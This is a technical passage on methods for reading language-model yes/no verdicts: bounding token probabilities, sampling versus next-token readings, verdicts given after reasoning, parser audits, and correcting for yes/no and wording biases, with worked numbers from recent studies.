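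When a verdict token is missing from the list, its probability still has an upper limit. Let $u$ be the probability left over after adding up the returned tokens, and let $s$ be the smallest returned probability. No unlisted token can exceed $s$, and all of them together hold exactly $u$. If $m$ forms of "no" are missing, their total probability is therefore at most

$$\min(u,\;m\,s)$$

Suppose an interface returns five tokens for the running example: "The" at 0.90, True at 0.03, "This" at 0.02, "It" at 0.015 and "Based" at 0.012. These add up to 0.977, so $u$ is 0.023 and $s$ is 0.012. If False has only one form, its probability is at most 0.012, and the renormalised probability of True is at least 0.03/0.042, or 0.71. If False has four forms, their combined probability could be as high as 0.023, which lowers the limit to 0.57. The upper limit is 1 in both cases. The actual value, 0.75,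 is inside both ranges, but a program that sets the probabilities of missing tokens to zero would return 1.

For DBRX, an open-weight model, Nguyen and colleagues count 16 tokens as yes and 30 as no, more than a list of 20 can hold. Most of these tokens have negligible probability, but the limit has to allow for them, so in practice the limit is often just $u$. If the list contains no yes or no tokens, it still limits the answer mass but doesn't determine the ratio at all.

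Gu and colleagues set the probabilities of missing tokens to zero, reasoning that the top five tokens held nearly all the probability. This may have introduced errors in their second task, which had nine possible digits. The two largest gaps between probabilities and frequencies in that task, 0.040 and 0.035, were for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, which spread their probability over several digits and returned only five tokens. Reporting the range shows whether the missing tokens could change the verdict.

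Sampling is the only option when an interface returns no probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues drew 23 samples per question from Claude 3 and Mistral-Large, 50 from Gemini 1.0 Pro and 48 from GPT-5. They read the other models' token probabilities directly, and didn't use both methods on any one model. GPT-5 reasons before it answers, so its samples vary in their reasoning as well as in their final token.

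With 23 samples, the standard error of the estimated yes rate can reach 10 percentage points. A model that answers yes 60% of the time would produce a majority of no answers in about 16% of such sets. A model that answers yes 3% of the time would produce only no answers in about half of them, and the study's estimate of its probability would then be 0. Most models in the study had probabilities near 0 or 1, where the majority verdict is fairly reliable.

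Small samples also bias some of the scores. Nguyen and colleagues measure consensus on a statement as twice the distance between the yes share and 0.5. If a model were evenly split between yes and no, its token probabilities would give a consensus of 0, but 23 samples would give 0.17 on average, because random variation in either direction counts as consensus. They chose 23 to match the average number of people who rated each statement, so the human scores have a similar bias. Scores from token probabilities don't have this bias, so comparisons between models scored that way and models scored from samples are slightly uneven.

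### Studies that used both methods

The largest comparison on fixed options comes from Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*. They had models answer World Values Survey questions as people from 59 countries. For four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared the first-token probabilities of the option letters with the letters in 100 replies per prompt, sampled at temperature 1. The prompt told the model to answer with one letter and showed three worked examples, all asking for the sum of 1 and 1, with the correct option in varying positions.

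Agreement is defined as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so it is 1 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 0 for distributions that share no option. Average agreement was 0.980 and the median was 0.996. The averages for individual models ranged from 0.960 to 0.992.

Two methods can score 0.980 and still give opposite verdicts. On a question with two options, they would get that score if one gave 58% yes and the other 42%. Near even odds, a score of 0.996 corresponds to a gap of about 7 percentage points.

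Sampling error could account for much of the shortfall, however. For $k$ options that all have a fair share of the probability, it produces an expected divergence of about

$$\frac{k-1}{8\,n\ln 2}$$

even when both methods measure the same thing. With 100 samples, that is 0.002 for two options and 0.005 for four. The median is therefore about what perfect agreement would look like. The mean is lower, so some questions must have had real gaps, and the averages don't show how often the leading option changed.

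In *MORABLES*, Marcuzzo and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers sampled at temperature 1 with that of the most probable options, using one sample per fable for 100 fables in each run. Over three runs, Llama 3.3 70B got 70.0% right with sampled answers and 71.0% with the most probable options, while GPT-4o got 83.0% and 81.5%. These figures support using either method to measure accuracy on this test. They are weak evidence that the frequencies of sampled answers match the token probabilities, because two methods can be equally accurate while choosing different answers to many questions.

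Answers longer than one token are a harder test. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* adjusts a model's output layer so that its answers to a question follow the mix of answers that people gave. For each of six models, the paper sampled 100 replies to each of 1,000 edited questions. It then scored how closely the sampled replies and the first-token probabilities each matched the human answers, with 1 as a perfect match. The sampled replies scored between 0.913 and 0.975, and the first-token probabilities scored between 0.928 and 0.978. The two scores differed by only 0.002 to 0.024 for any one model.

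Similar scores against the human answers don't prove that the readings match the samples. If people split evenly between two answers, a reading of 60/40 and a sample of 40/60 would score the same. The paper's direct comparison is better evidence, since the sampled frequencies closely followed the predicted probabilities for all six models. But the editing method trains for this result by pushing each answer's first-token probability towards the human share and making the rest of the answer nearly certain once the first token is in place. Without this training, an unedited model's first-token probabilities may predict its complete answers less well.

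Thelwall and Yang had only five runs per article, too few to compare frequencies article by article, so they grouped articles with the same rounded probabilities and counted the scores from the other runs. The probabilities matched these counts closely but not exactly, as one would expect if the distribution itself changes between runs.

When asked in a separate test to write the percentage chance of each score, the model most often answered 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one to four stars, but more than 90% of its scores for those articles were three stars. Percentages that a model writes therefore can't replace token probabilities or repeated samples as a forecast of its answers.

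The good agreement in these studies is due in large part to their prompts. When a model almost always opens with an option letter and then stops, the first token is usually the whole answer, so the two counts at the start of this section are nearly the same. With an answer mass of 0.99, the final yes rate can differ from the renormalised probability by at most one percentage point. In the running example, where the mass is 0.04, it can differ by up to 72 points.

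Jian and colleagues limit their conclusion to questionnaires with fixed options. The same limit applies to a yes/no question. If the prompt tells the model to reply with one word and the model does so, the token probabilities and the repeated samples will probably agree closely. A researcher who drops that instruction or lets the model explain itself before answering has to rerun the comparison on the new prompt.

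## Reading a verdict that comes after an explanation or reasoning

When a model explains itself before answering, the probability of its final verdict depends on the explanation. Once the model has written "so the statement is false", the final "False" is almost certain, and its probability measures only how well that word fits the text before it. On another run, the same model might have argued for the opposite verdict and given "True" an equally high probability.

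Models tend to follow the explanation or reasoning that precedes a verdict, even when it is wrong. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), when a finished chain of reasoning stated a wrong answer, models repeated that answer at rates between 63% and 100%, regardless of the reasoning behind it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), Qwen3-8B, acting as a judge, accepted 63.8% of another model's answers when it saw only the answers and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning. The paper's error rates imply that only about 36% of those answers were right, so the share of correct verdicts fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. A judge's own reasoning can help, however. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that a Qwen3 4B judge was less susceptible to every bias tested when it reasoned first.

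A high probability just before the verdict is not evidence that the model had already decided. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained a small classifier to predict Qwen3.5-4B's final answer from the model's internal state, on puzzles with several candidate answers. Sixteen tokens before the model wrote the answer in its conclusion, the classifier was right 18.2% of the time, about chance, and one token before, 85.7%.

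Han and colleagues also tested classifiers on the model's state just before it first named a wrong candidate. A classifier trained to predict the next candidate named was right 96.6% of the time, while one trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for chance. On exam questions that Qwen3-8B answered after reasoning, the final answer was the easier of the two to predict. The model, task and classifier all differed between the two experiments, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

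### Averaging over reasoning samples

A model's overall yes rate is an average over the reasoning it might produce. Let $x$ be the question and $r$ a reasoning trace, the text in which the model works towards its answer. Then

$$P(\text{yes}\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(\text{yes}\mid x,r)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\text{yes}\mid x,r_i),$$

where $r_1,\dots,r_n$ are traces sampled from the model.

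Suppose a researcher samples ten traces and reads the probability of yes at the end of each. Seven traces end at 0.99 and three at 0.01. The mean is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/10 = 0.696. A researcher who sampled only one trace would have seen a nearly certain verdict, and for three of the ten traces that verdict would have been no.

The researcher has to average the probabilities, not the log-odds. In this example, the mean log-odds are 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86. If the traces had ended at 0.9999 and 0.0001, averaging the log-odds would have given 0.98, although the yes rate would still have been 0.70.

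For a one-word reply, a single forward pass gives the yes rate without sampling error. This advantage nearly disappears when the verdict follows reasoning. In the example, a sampled yes/no answer has a variance of 0.696 × 0.304 = 0.212. Only 0.010 of this comes from drawing the final word, and the rest comes from differences between traces. Reading the yes probability after each of ten traces is therefore only about 5% more efficient than counting the ten written answers. Seven yes answers out of ten give a Wilson interval from 40% to 89%, and narrowing that interval much requires sampling more traces.

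A brief explanation can have the same effect as a much longer reasoning trace. Wang and colleagues measured the spread of judges' rating distributions with and without a brief explanation before the rating. When GPT-4o chose the better of two replies on RewardBench, a set of human preferences, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one.

Losing this spread can lower accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B scored each reply separately, using the mean of the rating distribution, explanations lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7%. When it compared two replies directly, explanations raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2%, so the reasoning helped more there than losing the spread hurt. Wang and colleagues generated only one explanation per prompt, with greedy decoding, so their results don't show how accurate an average over several explanations would have been.

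Readings taken before and after the reasoning also measure different things about correctness. *CALIBER* (2026) draws this distinction for confidence that models state in words, where an estimate made before reasoning is about whether the model is likely to solve the problem, and one made afterwards is about whether the answer it reached is right. In the invented example, 0.696 would be a sensible forecast that the next reply will say yes, but it doesn't reflect what the reasoning in a particular reply has established.

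### Four ways to take the verdict

Many recent models write their reasoning in a separate block between special markers, before the reply that the user sees. This gives the researcher four options.

| Method | What it measures | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let the model finish and parse the reply | One draw from the answers the model gives in use | The parser misreads or drops some replies |
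| Find the verdict in the finished reply and read the distribution there | The chance of yes after that particular text | The text has already settled the word, or the program reads the wrong position |
| Close the reasoning block empty and read at once | The verdict without reasoning | Reasoning would have changed the verdict |
| Stop the reasoning partway and force an answer | The verdict if the reasoning had ended there | Later reasoning would have changed it, or the model gives no valid answer |

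The second method needs care because the verdict words may appear several times in a reply. In "The statement is not true", the probability of "true" after "not" may be close to 1, although the verdict is false. It is safer to add the same answer stem after every finished trace and read the probabilities for the next token. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to get the log-odds between two answers without parsing any text.

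Closing the reasoning block before the model writes anything in it takes the least compute, and *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) does this to make the next word the answer. Some models have an official switch for this. Others always reason, so their training didn't include empty blocks, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge for part of their comparison. Even for Qwen3-8B, which has a switch, their results imply that forcing an empty block gave a yes rate about 11 percentage points higher than using the switch on one set of questions and 3 points lower on another.

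### Forcing an answer during the reasoning

To track a verdict through a trace, a researcher cuts the trace at successive points, closes the reasoning block at each one, adds an answer stem and records the answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the model can already give the correct answer at a given point from whether the answer stays correct at every later point. The second can be known only once the trace is complete.

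In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence of reasoning. The table shows their results for two models on three tasks. The last column covers only traces in which the answer changed at least once.

| Task | Model | Answer never changed | Average number of changes | Reasoning after last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
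| Multiple choice | Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 3.6 | 36% |
| Multiple choice | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 56.1% | 2.2 | 47% |
| Numerical answers | Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 7.2 | 43% |
| Numerical answers | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 9.9% | 13.0 | 40% |
| Choosing a software tool | Qwen3-4B | 97.7% | 0.2 | 41% |
| Choosing a software tool | GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 87.3% | 0.8 | 53% |

The first answer in each series comes before any reasoning, so on multiple-choice questions Qwen3-4B's answer without reasoning differed from its final answer at most 41% of the time. The true figure is lower because some answers changed and then changed back.

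Many changes were brief. When Datta and colleagues counted only changes that lasted for several sentences, the average number of changes for Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions fell from 3.6 to 0.6. They recorded only the leading option, so small shifts around a near tie would look the same as complete reversals. Recording the log-odds would distinguish the two.

Their abstract reports that Qwen3-4B's answers changed in only 32% of queries. That figure is an average over very different tasks. Almost no answers changed in tool choice, but a researcher working on numerical problems should expect far more changes.

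*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, forced answers began near chance and improved gradually. The paper also tested stopping DeepSeek-R1 early, once the confidence of a classifier reading its internal states reached a threshold. A 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. An 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens.

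The evidence that models decide early is weakest for arithmetic. *The Last Word Often Wins* stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each reasoning step on 200 GSM8K problems. Of the problems the models eventually got right, they could answer only 3.5% after the first step (95% interval 1.4% to 8.8%).

Readings of the network's internal layers also depend on the task. *MicroLens* (2026) took 258 questions that a model answered correctly and checked whether the answer was the top-ranked word at any layer before the reasoning began. The answer ranked first for 89% or 92% of simple retrieval questions, depending on the method, but for only 39% or 43% of questions that required combining facts. A plausible wrong answer ranked first at most 5% of the time, so the leniency of counting any layer doesn't explain the result.

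*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that, in three model families, the probability of the final answer often jumped within a single reasoning step and then barely changed. Before the jump, the models frequently made guesses with moderate confidence and later revised them. An answer forced at that stage may therefore predict the final answer poorly, even if it looks fairly confident.

Forcing an answer also adds text that the model would not have written at that point. Boppana and colleagues suggest this may be why, in smaller models, forced answers predicted the final answer less well than their classifier did. Their forced readings renormalise over four option letters, so the total probability on the answer options and the most probable token need checking at every point where the reasoning is cut off.

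### A yes/no verdict that reverses along the way

Kou and colleagues provide the closest test for yes/no verdicts. They asked models whether a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Answering yes fits the everyday reading of "some", and answering no fits the strictly logical one, in which the sentence is still true if all boys play. A second set of questions tested whether models take "or" to imply "not both".

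Reasoning lowered the yes rate of Qwen3-8B by 28 percentage points for "some" and 36 for "or", and that of Qwen3-32B by 51 and 47 points. Of 40 open models, 30 became significantly more literal on at least one of the two words, and so did GPT-5 when its reasoning effort rose from minimal to high. But switching reasoning on raised the yes rate of DeepSeek-V4-Pro for "some" by 9 points.

These are net changes, so the share of answers that changed may be larger.

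Kou and colleagues then forced answers at successive points in the traces, on 300 questions about "some". Qwen3-8B said yes 35.8% of the time with no reasoning, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. Stopping the reasoning at 128 tokens therefore gave a yes rate further from the final one than skipping the reasoning did. In 67.4% of the traces, the model said yes at one or more of the early cuts and no at the end. Some of these yes answers may have been brief changes, since up to eight cuts per trace gave several chances to record one. Qwen3-32B's yes rate also fell later in the traces, but it did not rise early on.

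Where Kou and colleagues cut a trace mattered more than how they cut it. They ended some traces with Qwen3's own stop phrase, which mentions limited time, and others with only the marker that closes the reasoning block. At 1,024 tokens, the drop for "some" was 21.8 points with the phrase and 24.4 without it. Invalid answers were a bigger problem for Qwen3.5-9B, where 1,163 traces gave at least one. Kou and colleagues dropped those traces, so the curve describes only traces that gave a valid answer at every cut.

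Neither verdict in this experiment is wrong, because ordinary usage permits both. On tasks with known answers, reasoning often helped the same models. For example, it raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers to yes/no questions. A verdict read from an empty reasoning block is a sound measure of the model with reasoning off, but not of a system that runs with reasoning on.

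### Replies that mislead a parser

Letting the model finish its reply avoids these problems, but the result then depends on the program that extracts the answer. Simple searches for the first or last verdict word fail in different ways, as these invented replies show.

| Reply | First match | Last match | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It sounds true, but it is false." | True | False | False |
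| "It is false. The reverse would be true." | False | True | False |
| "It is not true." | True | True | False |
| "True. Wait, the date is wrong, so I take that back." | True | True | False |

Asking for a fixed last line and parsing only that line prevents most such errors. Kou and colleagues require a line that begins with "Answer:" and count anything else as a hedge. The line may be missing if a long reply hits the token limit. Difficult questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the replies without this line are unlikely to be a random sample.

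*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that the failure rate of a parser that relies on fixed text patterns can vary widely across models and tasks. For Llama 3 8B, the patterns found no answer in 0.1% of replies on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but in 25.2% on GPQA. For EuroLLM models on ARC-Challenge, the failure rate was 97.6% at 1.7 billion parameters and zero at 9 billion. A low failure rate on one model or task is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

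Dropping replies that can't be parsed as yes or no can bias the yes rate. If 55% of replies parse as yes, 35% as no and 10% as neither, leaving out the last group gives a yes rate of 61%. The true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 65%, if the other replies were parsed correctly.

Contradictory replies should have their own category. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), they made up 47% of parsing failures, and answers buried in very long text made up another 31%. The paper excludes all parsing failures from its accuracy figures because it considers them the models' faults. That is a good reason to report the failures, but excluding them makes a model that contradicts itself look more accurate than it is.

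### Auditing a parser

An audit compares the parser's output with labels from people who have read the replies. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 replies from different tasks and model families, and reported that the parser extracted an answer from 98.7% with a false positive rate of 0.9%. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) collected 1,200 human labels, covering 100 questions from each of four tasks for three models, and correlated them with the results of both a pattern-based parser and a language model judge. Covering every combination of model and task is a good design, but a table of parser verdicts against human labels would also show whether the errors favour yes or no, which a correlation doesn't.

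A language model can replace the text patterns, but it needs the same audit. In *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human labels on 99 of 100 replies, consistent with an error rate between 0.2% and 5.4%. Kou and colleagues had less success with free-form replies about what a speaker meant. Their best model rater reached a kappa of only 0.57 with the human labels (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so they used fixed options for all their main results.

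For a yes/no question, the sample should include enough of each parser output. Suppose a parser labels 1,000 replies as 60 yes, 900 no and 40 unparsed. Two people label 50 of the yes group, 50 of the no group and all 40 unparsed replies, without seeing the parser's output. They find 40 real yes verdicts in the first group, 1 in the second and 10 in the third. The estimated number of yes replies is then

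$$60\times\frac{40}{50}+900\times\frac{1}{50}+10=76,$$

compared with the parser's 60.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 900 replies that the parser labelled no. One error in a sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate between 0.4% and 10.5%, or about 3 to 94 missed yes replies. Labelling 300 of the 900 and finding 6 errors would give the same estimate of 18 missed yes replies but narrow the range to between 8 and 39. A random sample of 100 from all 1,000 replies would contain only about six that the parser had labelled yes, far too few to measure how often that label is wrong.

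## Separating the judgement from habits of saying yes or no

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether an act was wrong, then whether the same act was right, and it answers "no" both times. Each answer looks like a clear verdict, but they conflict unless the model judges the act to be neither right nor wrong. Otherwise, at least one answer is partly due to a habit of saying "no".

The habit may be a preference for the word "no", or for the second option, which is also "no" if the instruction is "Answer yes or no". The model may also favour whichever term the question names, "wrong" in the first question and "right" in the second, which would push it towards yes in both. These preferences can add up or cancel out, and one answer doesn't show how much they contributed.

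### Asking the question both ways

In a balanced design, the researcher asks two oppositely worded questions about the same case and puts both answers on one scale. In this invented example, the researcher reads the renormalised probabilities for two questions about one act.

| Question | Yes | No | Answer means "wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was it wrong?" | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "Was it right?" | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

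The first question alone gives the verdict "not wrong", and the second alone gives "not right". Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, combine such a pair into a judgement $j$ and a bias $b$. Let $q_1$ be the probability of an answer meaning "wrong" when the question names "wrong", and $q_2$ the same probability when it names "right". Then

$$j=\frac{q_1+q_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{q_1-q_2}{2}.$$

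Here $j$ is (0.45 + 0.75)/2 = 0.60 and $b$ is (0.45 − 0.75)/2 = −0.15. The model leans towards "wrong", and a preference for no lowers the probability of yes by 0.15 in both questions. Without that preference, the probability of yes would be 0.60 for the first question and 0.40 for the second.

This interpretation assumes that the habit moves both probabilities by the same amount, which is impossible close to 0 or 1. With token probabilities, the researcher can instead assume that the habit shifts the log-odds of yes by the same amount for both questions. The judgement is then half the difference between the two questions' log-odds, and the habit is half their sum. In the example, the log-odds are −0.20 and −1.10, so the judgement is 0.45, or a probability of 0.61, and the habit is −0.65. The two methods nearly agree here but can differ more when the answers are confident.

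Both methods also require that exactly one of the two terms applies. This is usually the case for "true" and "false", but not always for "right" and "wrong". Eating lunch is neither morally right nor morally wrong, so a model can answer no to both "Is it right?" and "Is it wrong?" without being biased toward no.

### The word and its position

Opposite wordings do not separate the effect of the word "no" from the effect of its place in the instruction. To do that, the researcher also has to ask each wording with "no" printed first, which makes four prompts per case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), an earlier study by the same lead author, did this for ten models and 20 moral dilemmas. Each model was asked whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it.

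Let $d_1$ be the probability of endorsing the action when yes endorses it, minus the probability when no endorses it, with "yes" printed first. Let $d_2$ be the same difference with "no" printed first. The preference for a word keeps its sign when the order changes, and the preference for a position reverses, so

$$\text{word}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

These are full differences, so they are twice as large as $b$ for the same behaviour. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $d_1$ was −0.91, close to the limit of −1 that a model would reach by saying no to everything. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, in favour of the last option. Printing "no" first would therefore have reduced the difference to −0.49, which is still large. (Some of this model's replies could not be decoded, so the exact values are less certain than the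 direction.)

A model with a difference near zero may still have habits of saying yes or no. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a $d_1$ of only −0.08 and a word preference of −0.03. But when Huang replaced yes and no with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant yes, the model favoured the affirmative answer by 0.42. In the yes/no version, a tendency to affirm may have cancelled a preference for the word "no". The average over both wordings is safer than the bias figure because a constant tendency in either direction cancels out. Across models, this average had a median correlation of 0.87 with the decisions they stated in free text.

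A habit is also harder to detect on easy questions, where the model strongly favours one answer. Suppose a habit adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer in one wording and subtracts 1 in the other. If the judgement is evenly balanced, the answer's probability is 0.73 in the first wording and 0.27 in the second. If the judgement has log-odds of 4, the probabilities are 0.993 and 0.953. Gemini 3 Flash showed little overall bias in Huang's study, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini showed little bias on the yes/no wording even though 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it, which is much better evidence that the wording doesn't affect its answers.

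Reasoning before the answer reduced some of these effects. For example, it moved Sonnet 4.5's difference 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's preference for affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22, but a researcher who recorded only the difference would have missed this, because the difference stayed at about −0.08 at every level of reasoning effort.

### A million replies in six languages

Huang and colleagues then collected 1,104,574 replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The questions were about short stories, up to 105 per language, describing actions that ranged from acceptable to clearly wrong. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and some were negative interrogatives ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Depending on the prompt, the model had to write a free sentence, start its sentence with yes or no, or give a letter that stood for a full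 statement.

The study took two readings of each reply that had to start with yes or no. The first applied a fixed rule to the opening word alone, counting yes as affirming the term in the question. For the second, Claude Sonnet 5 judged what the whole sentence asserted, ignoring the opening word. Both readings came from the same text, so random variation between replies could not make them differ.

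With plain questions, the average bias $b$ in the opening word was −0.11, a preference for no. Questions that named "right" instead of "wrong" therefore got 22 percentage points more answers meaning "wrong" on average. The bias was towards no in all 48 combinations of model and language. Averaged over languages, $b$ ranged from −0.05 for GPT-6 luna and GPT-6.1 sol to −0.19 for Qwen3.8-27B. It also depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so a value measured in English is a poor estimate of the same model's bias in Chinese.

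Some of the −0.11 may reflect judgement rather than a habit of saying no. The models' preference for "no" was stronger on stories about acceptable acts than on stories about violations, which would happen if they considered some harmless acts neither wrong nor right.

When the models answered with a letter, they chose the second statement about 55% of the time, a preference of 0.05. They also favoured the statement that repeated the question's term, by 0.08. For Mistral Medium 3.5, these preferences were 0.12 and 0.20. Swapping the order of the statements cancels the preference for the second statement but not the preference for the repeated term, so a test that uses letters needs both orders and both wordings.

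Even so, the judgements averaged over both wordings ranked the stories similarly whether they came from opening words or letters (median correlation 0.93). A steady preference for no does the most harm when a researcher uses only one wording and counts yes answers.

Other studies of yes/no questions have found a preference for no. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), turning neutral questions with options A and B into yes/no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to no by 31% to 203% in English, depending on the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (Song, Yu and Yoon, 2025) attributes the effect more to the form of the answer than to its content, so it measures the effect by comparing yes/no and multiple-choice versions of questions that test the same knowledge.

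### What "yes" means after a negative question

The opening word of a reply conflicted with the whole sentence 3.3% of the time after plain questions and 31.3% of the time after negative questions. Three stronger judge configurations re-examined samples of these conflicts. They agreed with the whole-sentence reading in 93% to 96% of the sampled conflicts after negative questions, but in only about half of those after plain questions. The true rate for plain questions is probably below 3.3%, so the contrast is probably larger.

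"Yes" is ambiguous after a negative question. In reply to "Do you not oppose it?", it can mean "Yes, I oppose it" or "Yes, that's right, I don't". The table shows how often "yes" affirmed the term in the question, or "no" denied it, averaged over the eight models. The English wordings stand for similar constructions in the other languages.

| Question | English | Chinese | German | Japanese | Korean | French |
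|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't you think it was wrong?" | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| "Wasn't it wrong?" | 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.58 | – | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| "Do you not oppose it?" | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

In English, "yes" in reply to "Wasn't it wrong?" nearly always meant that the act was wrong, so the fixed rule works for that question. It fails badly for the same construction in Chinese and for "Do you not oppose it?" in English. The 31.3% figure is an average over all of these cases.

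More samples can't repair this, as a small calculation shows. Let $j$ be the share of replies that assert the term in the question, and $\pi$ the share in which yes affirms that term. If $\pi$ is the same whatever the judgement, then

$$P(\text{yes})=\pi j+(1-\pi)(1-j).$$

Suppose a model opposes an act in 90% of its replies and $\pi$ is 0.22. The probability of yes is then 0.22 × 0.9 + 0.78 × 0.1 = 0.276. More replies, or a reading of the next-token distribution, would measure this probability more precisely but wouldn't show that the model opposes the act, because a model with $\pi=1$ that opposed it in 27.6% of its replies would have the same probability of yes. If $\pi$ is 0.5, the probability of yes is 0.5 whatever the judgement.

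Asking the question in opposite words doesn't help either. If $\pi$ is also 0.22 for "Do you not support it?", both questions give a share of 0.276 after conversion to the same scale. The balanced design then gives a judgement of 0.276 and a bias of zero, with no sign of the error.

The judgement itself stayed much the same under negative wording. Judgements taken from whole sentences that began with yes or no had a median correlation of 0.94 with judgements from free sentences, but the opening words and the sentences in those same replies correlated at only 0.67. The correlation between the opening words and people's published ratings of how wrong the acts were fell from 0.60 under plain questions to 0.25 under negative ones, while the correlation for free sentences stayed at 0.63.

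A researcher who needs token probabilities can avoid negative questions. Huang and colleagues also recommend letters that stand for explicit statements, such as Z for "I oppose what Elsa did" and W for "I support what Elsa did", because a letter's meaning doesn't depend on how the question is phrased.

### Reversing what the words mean

An instruction can also redefine the words, by telling the model to answer "No" if a proposed answer is correct and "Yes" if it is incorrect. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested whether a model that gives poor verdicts under such instructions still has a usable judgement internally. Their main results cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each of which answered questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge and then judged its own answers.

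The method works on the hidden state, the list of numbers the network holds just before it writes its verdict.

1. Under the ordinary instruction, where "Yes" means correct, average the hidden states for correct answers and for incorrect ones. The difference between the averages gives a direction $w$, and a state's position along $w$ is a score for correctness.
2. Show the model the same question and answer under several instructions, such as Yes/No, True/False and A/B, and subtract one hidden state from another. The material is identical, so the difference comes from the instruction.
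3. Add differences between plain and negated questions from two other tasks, which ask whether one statement follows from another and whether a reply is safe.
4. Use singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to pick out the directions that recur across these differences. The median number was eight.
5. Remove those directions from $w$. If they form the columns of a matrix $E$, the new direction is $(I-EE^\top)w$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

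Steps 2 to 4 need no correct answers, which is why the title calls the method label-free. Step 1 does need them.

The table gives AUROCs for instructions that were not used to find the directions. The first two columns are for the model's own verdict, measured as the difference between the logits of the two answer words. The last two are for the hidden state, before and after removing the directions.

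| Changed instruction | Verdict, ordinary meaning | Verdict, changed | Hidden state, original $w$ | Hidden state, isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.788 | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.779 | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.794 | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| "Is the answer incorrect?" | 0.788 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

These figures measure ranking, not the share of verdicts that were right, so a constant preference for "No" would not have lowered them. The models must have changed how they ranked the answers, most likely because they applied the new meaning to only some of the questions.

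The averages hide large differences between models. When "No" meant correct, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.479, about chance, while Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.802, close to its usual 0.83. Reversing the digits barely lowered the scores of any of the four models, perhaps because "0" and "1" have weaker everyday meanings than "No" and "False".

The original direction $w$ often failed where the model succeeded. On TriviaQA with the negated question, Qwen2.5-14B's verdict scored 0.853, but $w$ scored 0.174. The model had answered the question as negated, while $w$ apparently still tracked the word the model was about to output. Removing the directions raised $w$'s score to 0.829.

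To check that the isolated score reflected the model's judgement and not only the correct answers, Jang and colleagues refitted $w$ to the model's ordinary verdicts. They then applied it, with the directions removed, to hidden states under the negated question. Where the ordinary and negated verdicts contradicted each other, $w$ still predicted the ordinary verdict with a median AUROC of 0.953. So the hidden state contained information about the ordinary verdict, but this doesn't show that the model used it.

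The method is more useful for diagnosis than for routine scoring, because it needs access to the network's internals and its scores under changed instructions are about the same as the ordinary yes/no verdict's 0.788. A researcher who can choose the instruction can score nearly as well without the method by letting "Yes" mean correct. Using an earlier layer may also work. An unmodified direction fitted halfway through the network scored 0.781 when "No" meant correct, the same as the isolated score at the final layer.

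### Subtracting a baseline

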